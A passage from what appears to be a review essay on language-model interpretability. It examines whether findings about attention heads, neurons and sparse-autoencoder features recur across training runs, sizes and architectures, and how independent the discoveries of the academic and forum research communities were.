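| Share of variation in the layer's output preserved | 1.00 | 0.16 | 0.70 | 1.00 |

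The autoencoder has a small advantage on the first two measures and a larger one on the third, although the paper calls that score unstable. Keeping only the ten most active neurons makes them almost as easy to describe as the autoencoder's features, but discards 84% of the variation in the layer's output, compared with 30% for the autoencoder. Easily described neurons therefore account for only a small part of what the layer does.

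An untrained layer with random weights does nearly as well as the trained neurons on the first two measures, so high scores on those measures are weak evidence of what the model has learned. This suggests a less favorable reading of the paper's title.

The researcher who found no clear pattern for 36 of 50 neurons also examined 50 autoencoder features, without knowing which was which, and found no clear pattern for 35 of them. Transcoders, sparse networks trained to predict a feed-forward layer's output from its input, did better, with no clear pattern for 23 of 50 features. But much of their advantage came from features for surface properties such as punctuation. This was one person's judgement of one layer, but it suggests that sparse autoencoders had not solved the problem that motivated them, at least in this model.

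The neurons and the transcoder's features were also mostly different. Only 5.7% of the neurons had a nearly identical counterpart among the transcoder's output directions, and 41% had nothing similar. One possible explanation is that superposition is common, in which case a good transcoder should separate mixed neurons into simpler features that point in new directions. Another is that the transcoder produced features that the model doesn't use. The paper's results don't show which explanation is right.

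Interventions could help decide this, and Saphra and Wiegreffe note that autoencoder features need causal tests just as neurons did. The paper includes one such test, which tries to change a single fact, such as which continent a country is in. It succeeded about 1% of the time with neurons and 0.2% with autoencoder features. Facts may be harder to change than verb forms, but neither neurons nor features allowed anything close to the control that Bau and colleagues achieved over tense with one neuron of a recurrent network.

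## Whether the findings recur across training runs, sizes and architectures

Both lines of research take much of their evidence from a few published models, such as BERT-base and GPT-2 Small. Finding the same thing in one BERT and one GPT is weak evidence that it recurs, because training starts from random weights and another run of either model might not show it. If the two models differ, the reason could be the training objective, whether the model can attend to later tokens, the training text or chance. Comparisons are more informative when they change one thing at a time, such as the random seed, size, training objective or architecture. Researchers can also examine untrained networks, where training can't have caused anything they find.

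### New training runs of the same model

*The MultiBERTs* (Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes an artifact, one particular trained model, from the procedure that produced it. Most published results about BERT come from a few artifacts, although researchers usually want to draw conclusions about the procedure. Sellam and colleagues therefore trained BERT-base 25 times, changing only the starting weights and the order of the training text. They also released 28 snapshots from each of five runs.

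"The MultiBERTs" proposed a way to estimate how far a result depends on the particular models tested. The method draws 25 models at random from the paper's 25, so that some appear more than once and others not at all, and does the same with the test examples. It then recalculates the average result, and repeats this many times. If the averages vary widely, the result is uncertain.

The original BERT scored within the range of the 25 new models on most language tasks, but it beat all of them at recognising duplicate questions and did worse than all of them on a question-answering test, perhaps partly because the training setups differed slightly. These tests measured the models' answers and did not examine their attention heads. Chen and colleagues studied syntactic attention using the five sets of snapshots and their own training runs.

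For decoders, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, tested directly whether the same heads reappear. They trained 26 kinds of small GPT-type model, with 2 to 12 layers. Most kinds had 50 training runs each, and the 12-layer models, which have the size of GPT-2 Small, had five. To compare two heads, they used the cosine similarity of their attention patterns, which is 1 for identical patterns and 0 for patterns that don't overlap, and averaged it over 100 prompts. The stability of a head h is then

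stability(h) = average over the other runs of (similarity between h and its best match in the same layer)

In a model with eight layers of eight heads, average stability was about 1.0 in the first layer but 0.70 in the fifth. Other models showed a similar dip in the middle layers, and the dip was larger in deeper models.

Two heads can get a high similarity score without doing the same job. If one head always attends to the previous token and another always attends to the first token, their patterns on a prompt of n tokens agree only at the first two positions. Their similarity is therefore 2/n, which is 0.4 for five tokens and 0.04 for 50. This effect may partly explain why Bali and colleagues found that stability fell sharply as prompts grew from 5 to 50 tokens. Two heads that both attend mostly to an attention sink when inactive will also match well, whatever they do when active.

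The dip in similarity between runs in the middle layers may partly reflect how much heads within a layer resemble each other. Heads in the early and late layers tend to be similar to others in their own layer, so almost any of them will have a close match in another run. Middle-layer heads are more distinctive, which makes them harder to match.

The stability of heads also depends on the training settings. Bali and colleagues replaced the Adam optimizer with AdamW, which also shrinks the weights a little at each step. Heads became clearly more stable in the 8-layer and 12-layer models, while perplexity hardly changed. Two laboratories could therefore train models with similar perplexity on the same data and find different heads in them.

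The residual stream was more stable than the heads that write to it. Bali and colleagues compared residual streams with a measure that ignores rotations, so its scores are on a different scale from the scores for heads. The size of the difference between the two sets of scores therefore means little, but the result suggests that different sets of heads can produce similar vectors.

### The same role in different heads

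Bali and colleagues also looked for matches in every layer, but this raised stability only slightly, because most heads' best matches were at about the same depth. Matching by attention pattern can still miss a role that recurs, because a head with a different pattern might do the same job, or several heads might share it. To find such cases, researchers have to look for the role itself.

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, did this in the Pythia family of decoders. They used 154 snapshots of each model, taken over 300 billion tokens of training. One of their tasks was the sentence about Mary and John from *Interpretability in the Wild*, which the model should complete with "Mary", not "John". The Pythia models solve it roughly as follows:

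1. Induction heads and heads that detect repeated tokens register that "John" has appeared twice.
2. Inhibition heads use this information to steer later heads away from "John".
3. Name-mover heads attend to "Mary" and copy the name to the output. Copy-suppression heads lower the score of "John".

For each step, Tigges and colleagues calculated

importance = effect of disabling the heads with this role / effect of disabling every component that could supply the step

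For example, if disabling the inhibition heads lowered the model's preference for "Mary" by 1.2, and disabling everything that feeds the name-mover heads lowered it by 2.0, the inhibition heads' importance would be 60%. In models with 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the importance values were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the last step. They stayed fairly steady once the circuit had formed.

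The heads that filled these roles changed during training. In Pythia-160M, head 6 of layer 4 became a name-mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at 30 billion, when other heads took over. The model's main successor head, which continues sequences such as "Thursday, Friday", lost this function late in training, just as a head in another layer gained it.

Tigges and colleagues measured how much a circuit's membership changed by dividing the number of components that two versions share by the number that appear in either. Two circuits of ten components with six in common would score 6/14, or 0.43. Membership was more stable in larger models, but the circuit for choosing "he" or "she" changed considerably even late in training.

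Tigges and colleagues counted a head only if it passed a test for its role, so they were looking for an algorithm they already had in mind. Their method could still have revealed a switch to another algorithm, because the named heads would then have explained less of the effect.

The circuit was nearly the same across model sizes, but Pythia-160M's version lacked the heads that detect repeated tokens in the larger models. Copy-suppression heads helped in Pythia by lowering the score of the wrong name, whereas in GPT-2 Small they lowered the score of the right one.

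Models of different sizes also formed induction heads at similar points in training, most of them soon after 2 billion tokens, in line with the earlier results of Olsson and colleagues. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) reports that heads which may help distinguish the meanings of ambiguous words developed similarly in Pythia models with 14 million and 410 million parameters.

All the Pythia models share a basic design and training data, and the tasks were simple enough for small models to perform. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that harder tasks may allow a greater variety of algorithms. The evidence on training time comes from snapshots of the same run, so it shows that a role can persist when different heads take it over, but not that a new run would produce that role.

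### Models without attention heads

Mamba is a language model without attention heads. It processes text one token at a time and stores information about earlier tokens in a running state. A short convolution also mixes each position with the few positions before it. *Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2024) compares a Mamba model with Pythia-160M, a model of similar size trained on the same text with the same tokenizer.

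Researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on every layer of a Pythia model and a Mamba model, then ran both models on a million tokens. For each Pythia feature, they took the highest correlation with any Mamba feature. Repeating the calculation for two easier comparisons shows how much of the mismatch has causes other than architecture.

| What differs | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| Only the autoencoder's training run | 0.81 |
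| Pythia's training run as well | 0.76 |
| The architecture, with Mamba in place of the second Pythia | 0.74 |

Changing the architecture therefore made little more difference than a new training run did. The comparison slightly favours Mamba, which has 24 layers to Pythia's 12 and so twice as many features to match. Matching features usually lay at similar relative depths. Individual neurons hardly matched.

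Wang and colleagues also looked for an induction circuit in Mamba. They replaced some of its activations with those from an altered text and measured how much its preference for the correct continuation fell. In a text such as "A B C … A", a transformer's previous-token head records "A" at the position of "B". In Mamba, the convolution combines "A" and "B" one position later, at "C", and layer 17 stores the combination in its running state. When "A" appears again, the model retrieves "B".

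This is strong evidence that induction does not require attention heads, although it comes from a qualitative analysis of one model. The result is consistent with the view that training on text leads networks to learn certain algorithms, and that the architecture determines how those algorithms are implemented.

*Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) reports a similarity of 0.78 between the activations of Mamba and transformer circuits but only 0.23 between their functions, and says that just 5% of features could transfer between the architectures. Wang and colleagues matched features by when they are active, so their high correlations do not rule out such differences in function.

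### What untrained networks can do

In *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, Zhang and Bowman (2018) tested recurrent networks trained on the same data, with much the same architecture but different training objectives. They trained probes to predict each word's part of speech and its supertag, a more detailed label that shows how the word can combine with others in a sentence. They also probed a network with random weights.

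The table shows the accuracy of probes on the first layer, with different amounts of labelled text. The trained network learned from 63 million sentences to predict words in both directions. The baseline gives each word its most common label.

| Label and share of the labelled text | Trained | Untrained | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 100% | 96.7% | 93.7% | 89.9% |
| Part of speech, 1% | 94.8% | 74.5% | 81.8% |
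| Supertag, 100% | 93.0% | 85.4% | 71.6% |
| Supertag, 1% | 83.9% | 60.9% | 62.3% |

The untrained network came close to the trained one when the probe had all the labelled text, about 50,000 sentences, but fell below the baseline when the probe had only about 500. Zhang and Bowman suspected that the probe had memorised which combinations of neighbouring words go with which labels. In support of this, they found that probes could identify a word's neighbours better from untrained networks than from any trained one.

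The training objective mattered too. With 5 million training sentences, networks trained to translate did almost as well as those trained to predict words in both directions. Networks trained to copy their input did worse than the untrained network when the probe was trained on all the labelled text.

The untrained network's first layer did better than its second on parts of speech, at 93.7% compared with 90.5%. So when parts of speech are easiest to find in an early layer, training is not necessarily the reason. However, these were recurrent networks, and the result might differ for BERT.

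In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran a similar control for sparse autoencoders. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and replaced the weights with random numbers, keeping the trained embeddings in some versions. For each autoencoder, a language model described 100 features, then used each description to judge whether marked tokens activated that feature.

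The scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped in the largest model, but the randomised versions scored noticeably lower in the smallest models. As a further control, Heap and colleagues gave each token a new random embedding every time it appeared, and the scores fell almost to chance. Random weights can therefore produce features that are easy to describe, as long as the same token always enters the network as the same vector.

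The features were nevertheless different. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens:

entropy = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is a token's share of the feature's total activity. A feature that responds only to "bank" has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 3. Entropy rose with depth in the trained models, which suggests that features in later layers are more abstract, but it stayed lower in the randomised ones, whose features mostly responded to one or a few tokens.

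This weakens the comparison between Pythia and Mamba. The most highly correlated pairs were mostly simple features that respond to a single token, and two networks that read the same tokens could have such features without learning anything. More complex features usually had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8. Comparing an untrained Pythia with an untrained Mamba would show how much of the average correlation of 0.74 comes from training.

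Results like these make a high score weaker evidence that a model has learned something. They do not show that trained models have learned nothing, a conclusion Heap and colleagues explicitly reject. They also do not affect findings that random networks fail to reproduce, such as BERT's direct-object heads. Findings based on interventions are also safer, because an untrained model has no preference for "Mary" that a researcher could remove by disabling heads.

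### A family of solutions

Nobody has a complete list of the ways a large model could solve a task, so it is hard to judge how similar two solutions are. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) chose tasks for which such a list can be derived mathematically. They trained small networks to combine two elements of a group, which is a set with a rule for combining its members. One example is adding hours on a clock. Another is finding the single rearrangement of five objects that has the same effect as two rearrangements in a row.

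The networks represent each element a by a matrix ρ(a), chosen so that multiplying matrices corresponds to combining elements:

ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab)

A network looks up the matrices for a and b, then multiplies them. To score each possible answer c, it multiplies the result by ρ(c⁻¹), the matrix for the element that undoes c, and adds up the diagonal entries. This sum is largest when c is the right answer.

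On a 12-hour clock, the matrices are rotations, and the score is

score(c) = 2 cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 12)

where k is a whole number that determines how far each hour turns the clock. For 7 + 8, the right answer is 3. With k = 1, the answer 3 scores 2 and the answer 4 scores 1.73. With k = 5, they score 2 and −1.73. Either value of k gives the right answer, and a network that uses both separates the two answers more clearly, with totals of 4 and 0.

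For rearrangements of five objects, the main network relied on two of the six useful families of matrices. Those two families explained 84.8% of the variation in its output scores. When Chughtai and colleagues removed the rest of the output, the network's error did not change, so the unexplained part appears to be mostly noise.

Networks with different starting weights and architectures used the same general algorithm, but they differed in which families of matrices they learned, how many, and in what order. Chughtai and colleagues took this as evidence for weak universality, or shared principles, and against strong universality. Someone who didn't know the formula might compare a clock network that uses k = 1 with one that uses k = 5 and conclude that they had nothing in common.

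Language models might vary in a similar way, as the changing heads in Pythia suggest. But researchers have no comparable formula for grammar or for the meaning of a text, so they can't yet tell which differences between two language models come only from using different members of one family.

### The strongest test for each finding

Researchers have tested the findings that both communities made in very different ways. A gap in the table means that the studies named did not cover the point, although others may have.

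| Finding | Strongest test of recurrence | Result | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention heads with recognisable jobs | Tigges and colleagues, across sizes and training time; Wang and colleagues, for induction in Mamba | Roles persist while heads change, and induction occurs without attention | Induction heads in BERT; syntactic heads in repeated runs of a decoder |
| Misleading attention patterns | Wen and colleagues, with 40 starting points on a bracket task | Similar accuracy with very different patterns | The same test on language models |
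| No-op attention | Bondarenko and colleagues, with altered attention in BERT, OPT and a vision transformer | Extreme values shrink in all three | BERT with attention weights that need not add up to one |
| Feed-forward neurons as pairs of a pattern and an output | Geva and colleagues, with values from two decoders and random vectors | The pairing follows from the formula, and values in both models favour related words more than random vectors do | Repeated training runs; a random control for the keys |
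| Readable intermediate predictions | Belrose and colleagues, on several families of decoders | The logit lens fails in some models where the tuned lens works | Repeated training runs; BERT's own output head at every layer |
| Order of layers | Li and Subramani, with the same probes on 25 encoders and decoders | Word identity is easiest to find in early layers in every model | Grammar before meaning in repeated runs; untrained transformers |
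| Neurons with a single meaning | Gurnee and colleagues, on five training runs of GPT-2 | 1.3% of neurons recur in GPT-2 Medium | Feed-forward neurons in repeated runs of BERT |

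## How independent the discoveries were and what their agreement is worth

Retraining a model tests whether a finding depends on one particular model. A second group of researchers can test whether it depends on who studied it and how, and this test is better if they did not start from the first group's results. The two communities sometimes read each other's papers, so independence varies between findings.

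Citations are the best available record of who had read what. If a paper cites an earlier one, its authors knew of the earlier work by the time they published. A missing citation is weaker evidence that they didn't, because they may have known the work and not cited it, or heard the idea in conversation.

### Attention heads

Research on attention heads is the clearest case of one community building on the other. Elhage and colleagues say that they follow and benefited from several earlier papers on attention heads. They trace the study of attention patterns to visualisations by Llion Jones, one of the transformer's designers. For the rest of the research on BERT, they refer readers to a 2020 review by Rogers, Kovaleva and Rumshisky.

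By the end of 2021, the researchers at Anthropic also had personal contact with academic researchers, so they were not isolated from BERT-era analysis. Their acknowledgements thank Martin Wattenberg and Peter Hase for detailed feedback, and Samuel Bowman for his support. Wattenberg had just co-written "An Interpretability Illusion for BERT", and Bowman had co-written an early study of what probes can find in untrained networks.

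The finding that attention patterns can mislead has a similar history. Elhage and colleagues discuss the academic debate over whether attention can serve as an explanation, and offer their three kinds of composition as a way to classify how a pattern can mislead. They consider the use of their mathematics for reverse engineering new, but not the mathematics itself. Dong and co-authors, for example, had already broken an attention network down into the same paths.

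Induction heads seem to have been a new discovery of transformer circuits research. BERT-era researchers had not reported them, so they are not an example of agreement between the two communities.

### Intermediate predictions

The history of intermediate predictions is different. *interpreting GPT*, the August 2020 blog post that introduced the logit lens, presents it as an observation the blogger had "not seen made elsewhere". The post describes other work on transformer internals as mostly about where attention goes.

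Wallat and colleagues published their trained output heads for BERT two months later and did not cite the post. They explain that their method combined two kinds of earlier work. Some studies, including the one by Tenney and colleagues, had trained probes on each layer to find grammatical information, and other researchers had collected fill-in-the-blank sentences about facts. Wallat and colleagues didn't need the logit lens to arrive at their experiment, so the two discoveries were probably independent.

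A closer match to the logit lens appeared in December 2020, in the paper that described feed-forward layers as key-value memories. In its last experiment, Geva and colleagues multiplied the residual stream at each of their model's 16 layers by the output matrix, which is the logit lens without the normalisation step. They checked how often the highest-scoring word was already the model's final prediction. This was true for roughly a third of the texts in the bottom few layers, and the share rose quickly from layer 10. The probability of the model's final prediction rose similarly.

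They also looked at cases where a feed-forward layer changes the leading word. The new leading word was rarely the one that the layer's own output favoured most. It was usually a compromise, a third word that ranked first once the model added the two vectors.

The published version of this paper cites neither the blog post nor Wallat and colleagues, although its reference list includes work from 2021. So three groups read predictions from intermediate layers within about four months of each other, and neither of the later two cited an earlier one.

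The lines of research came together in 2022. In March, Geva and colleagues cited both Elhage and colleagues and Wallat and colleagues in their paper on the concepts that feed-forward values promote. They credited the projection onto the vocabulary to their own earlier paper and did not mention the logit lens. A month later, in *LM-Debugger*, Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) cited the logit lens blog post as earlier work that interprets intermediate vectors as words.

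*LM-Debugger* presents an interactive tool that adds the feed-forward updates to this picture. For each layer, it shows the top-ranked words before and after the update, and the ten neurons that contributed most. When a 24-layer GPT-2 is given "This book is for", the top-ranked words in the first 11 layers mostly concern a purpose, such as "sale", and in later layers they shift to readers, such as "beginners". Users can also activate neurons themselves. Activating two that promote words about software changed GPT-2's top completions of "My wife is working as a" from "nurse" and "teacher" to "software" and "programmer".

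Dar and colleagues also cited the blog post later that year. By then, academic researchers knew about the lens and were extending it, so their results do not count as separate discoveries.

Later descriptions make the early work look more connected than it was. Belrose and colleagues list the March 2022 paper among the uses of the logit lens, and Rai and colleagues say it showed that the lens can interpret weights. Both describe the mathematics fairly, but a reader of only these summaries might think that Geva and colleagues took the method from the blog post. The citations in their first two papers don't support that.

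### The remaining findings

The two 2019 papers on no-op attention, by Clark and colleagues and by Vig and Belinkov, appeared at the same BlackboxNLP workshop, so neither group is likely to have started from the other's published results. However, both groups belonged to academic NLP, so their agreement is within one research community.

Xiao and colleagues found attention sinks in 2023 while working on a practical problem with long texts, and it is unclear whether the 2019 papers influenced them.

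Geva and colleagues credit Sukhbaatar and colleagues with noticing earlier that feed-forward layers resemble memories. The academic papers were already well known when Miller and Neo described their "an" neuron in 2023. But the pairing of keys and values follows from the layer's formula, so two groups could easily have noticed it separately.

Both communities found shallow patterns in lower layers and semantic patterns in upper layers, but it is hard to say whether these discoveries were independent because both had reason to expect this order. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that image researchers had reported by 2014 that lower layers encode local features. Geva and colleagues say that their own results agree with earlier studies of language models. Researchers who expect this order may find it more readily, even if they have never read one another's papers.

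In their work on neurons shared by several models, Gurnee and colleagues name Bau and colleagues as an inspiration, but it is unclear whether either of the two 2020 papers on polysemantic neurons influenced the other.

The table sorts the pairs into four groups. "Continued" means the later researchers acknowledged the earlier work. "Parallel" means two groups published within a few months of each other with no sign of contact. "Rediscovered" would mean the later group reported a finding long after it was first published, without knowing about the earlier work.

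| Finding | Work compared | Relation | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention heads with recognisable jobs | BERT-era papers of 2019; Elhage and colleagues in 2021 | Continued | The later paper says it follows the earlier ones |
| Misleading attention patterns | Debate of 2019; Elhage and colleagues in 2021 | Continued | The later paper discusses the debate |
| No-op attention in BERT and GPT-2 | Clark and colleagues; Vig and Belinkov, both in 2019 | Parallel | Same workshop |
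| No-op attention in BERT and attention sinks | Clark and colleagues in 2019; Xiao and colleagues in 2023 | Unclear, possibly rediscovered | Different starting point, four years apart |
| Intermediate predictions in GPT-2 and BERT | *interpreting GPT*; Wallat and colleagues, both in 2020 | Parallel | Two months apart, no citation, separate origins |
| Intermediate predictions in two decoders | *interpreting GPT*; Geva and colleagues, both in 2020 | Parallel | Four months apart, no citation |
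| Feed-forward neurons as pairs of a pattern and an output | Geva and colleagues in 2020; Miller and Neo in 2023 | Unclear | The pairing also follows from the formula |
| Order of layers | Tenney and colleagues in 2019; Anthropic's study of neurons in 2022 | Unclear | Research on image models had already suggested such an order |
| Neurons that several models share | Bau and colleagues in 2018; Gurnee and colleagues in 2024 | Continued | The later paper names the earlier one as an inspiration |
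| Polysemantic neurons | *Zoom In*; Mu and Andreas, both in 2020 | Unclear | Same year, influence not established |

No pair is clearly a rediscovery, although Saphra and Wiegreffe say newer research often rediscovers earlier findings. They also describe how the communities could miss each other's work. Many academics did not know that a second community was growing on forums and chat servers, and the newcomers may have assumed that academics were absent because they weren't interested. Popular guides for newcomers often start their reading lists in 2021 or 2022, which leaves out most BERT-era analysis.

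The two lines of research were never completely separate. A LessWrong post from May 2021 had the same title as the paper on knowledge neurons in BERT and linked to the logit lens. At least some forum members were evidently following academic work.

### When agreement counts as evidence

In 1981, the philosopher of science William Wimsatt called a result robust if scientists can reach it in several independent ways. Agreement between methods makes a result more credible to the extent that the methods would not fail in the same way. For example, we are confident that a table is in front of us partly because we can both see and touch it, and a trick of the light would not affect what we feel.

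Wimsatt also warned that results can seem robust when they are not. Several mathematical models in evolutionary biology had led to the conclusion that natural selection between groups is rarely effective. The models differed in many details but shared a simplifying assumption about how new groups form, and this assumption made group selection look weaker. More models with the same assumption would have given the same result without making it more reliable.

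Complete independence is rare and hard to define exactly. In 2018, Jonah Schupbach proposed the more practical approach of asking which other explanations a new result rules out. A second result is valuable if we would expect it under our favoured explanation but not under a rival that could also explain the first.

Brownian motion is a good example. In 1827, the botanist Robert Brown saw tiny particles from pollen grains moving about in water. The particles might have been alive, and looking at pollen from more plants could not have ruled this out. Brown ruled it out when he saw the same movement in powdered glass and minerals. Later experiments had to exclude other explanations, such as currents in the water.

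A second researcher who looks at BERT's attention maps can confirm that the first read them correctly, but the maps may still be a poor guide to what the heads do. Removing a head or changing how attention works is a better test of that.

### A worked example

A simple calculation shows how much difference independence can make. Suppose a method reports a certain structure with probability 0.8 if the structure is real and 0.2 if it is not. These numbers are only illustrative, since nobody has measured such rates for the methods discussed here. A single positive report is then 0.8 / 0.2 = 4 times as likely if the structure is real. Two independent positive reports are

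(0.8 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.2) = 16

times as likely.

Now suppose that the second report simply repeats the first with probability c, and is otherwise independent. The ratio becomes

0.8 × (c + 0.8(1 − c)) / (0.2 × (c + 0.2(1 − c)))

If c is 0.5, the ratio is (0.8 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.6) = 6. If the second report always repeats the first, the ratio is 4, so the second adds no evidence. The last column of the table shows the probability that the structure exists, given both reports and a starting probability of 50%.

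| Chance that the second report repeats the first | Ratio in favour of a real structure | Probability that it is real |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16 | 94% |
| 10% | 11.7 | 92% |
| 50% | 6 | 86% |
| 100% | 4 | 80% |

Even a little dependence matters. A 10% chance of repetition lowers the ratio by more than a quarter.

The calculation also assumes that the method can tell real structure from false structure, which is not always true. Bolukbasi and colleagues showed people the top sentences for BERT's coordinates and for random directions, and these people found patterns in 80% of the sets for coordinates and 82% of the sets for random directions. If we use these figures in place of 0.8 and 0.2 to test whether single coordinates are special, each report of a pattern has a ratio of about 0.98. Even many independent reports would therefore give us no reason to think that single coordinates are special.

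Unpublished failures also weaken the evidence. If five teams independently look for a structure that doesn't exist, and each has a 20% chance of a false positive, the chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. If the structure does exist, at least one team is almost certain to report it. When only successful teams publish, at least one positive report favours a real structure by about 1.5 to 1, instead of 4 to 1.

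### Separate researchers and separate methods

Two reports can depend on each other even if the researchers never had contact. If both groups use the same instrument and it produces a false pattern, both will probably report that pattern, which has the same effect in the formula as copying.

Suppose two unconnected teams use the same instrument, which would nearly always mislead them in the same way, so c is 0.9. The ratio is then about 4.3, barely higher than for one report. Now suppose a single team uses two unrelated instruments. Its members may interpret the second result to fit the first, so c is 0.25 rather than zero, and the ratio is 8.5. With these numbers, one team with two instruments provides much better evidence than two teams with one.

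The logit lens and the similar experiment by Geva and colleagues used nearly the same method, projecting intermediate vectors with the final output matrix. Their agreement still shows that the result was not peculiar to GPT-2 or to a few well-chosen examples, because the blog post relied on a handful of passages in GPT-2, while Geva and colleagues used 4,000 texts and a different decoder. But the method assumes that all layers use the same space. Geva and colleagues themselves called this assumption naive, and the lens later failed on other decoders for roughly this reason. A third group using the same projection on GPT-2 would not have discovered the problem, because the lens worked on that model.

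Wallat and colleagues used trained heads rather than the blogger's lens, and apparently had no contact with the blogger. But the ratios can be multiplied only when both reports are of the same structure. The lens and the trained heads test different things, so multiplying the ratios would overstate how far the two results support each other.

Elhage and colleagues knew that earlier papers had described positional heads, so they may have been more inclined to look for them. But their evidence was partly different, because they also used the weights to trace how a previous-token head supplies information to an induction head. Reading about positional heads in BERT could suggest where to look, but it could not create this connection in a new model's weights. The second result therefore adds more than another look at attention maps would, although it concerns only previous-token heads in small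 decoders.

For the same reason, it matters little whether Xiao and colleagues had read the 2019 papers. Reading them might have led the team to remove the first tokens from memory, but it could not have made the model's predictions fail. Their experiment tests whether models would work equally well without these tokens, which attention maps cannot settle. By contrast, the gradients and vector lengths for [SEP] in BERT are related quantities, so they count as less than two separate results even though different teams measured them.

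Agreement that each feed-forward neuron pairs a key with a value is not evidence that training has given those vectors any meaning. The feed-forward formula guarantees the pairing, so the probability of reporting it is 1 either way, and the likelihood ratio is also 1.

Even fully independent teams with different instruments can't rule out that a finding results from the transformer's design if they all study ordinary transformers.
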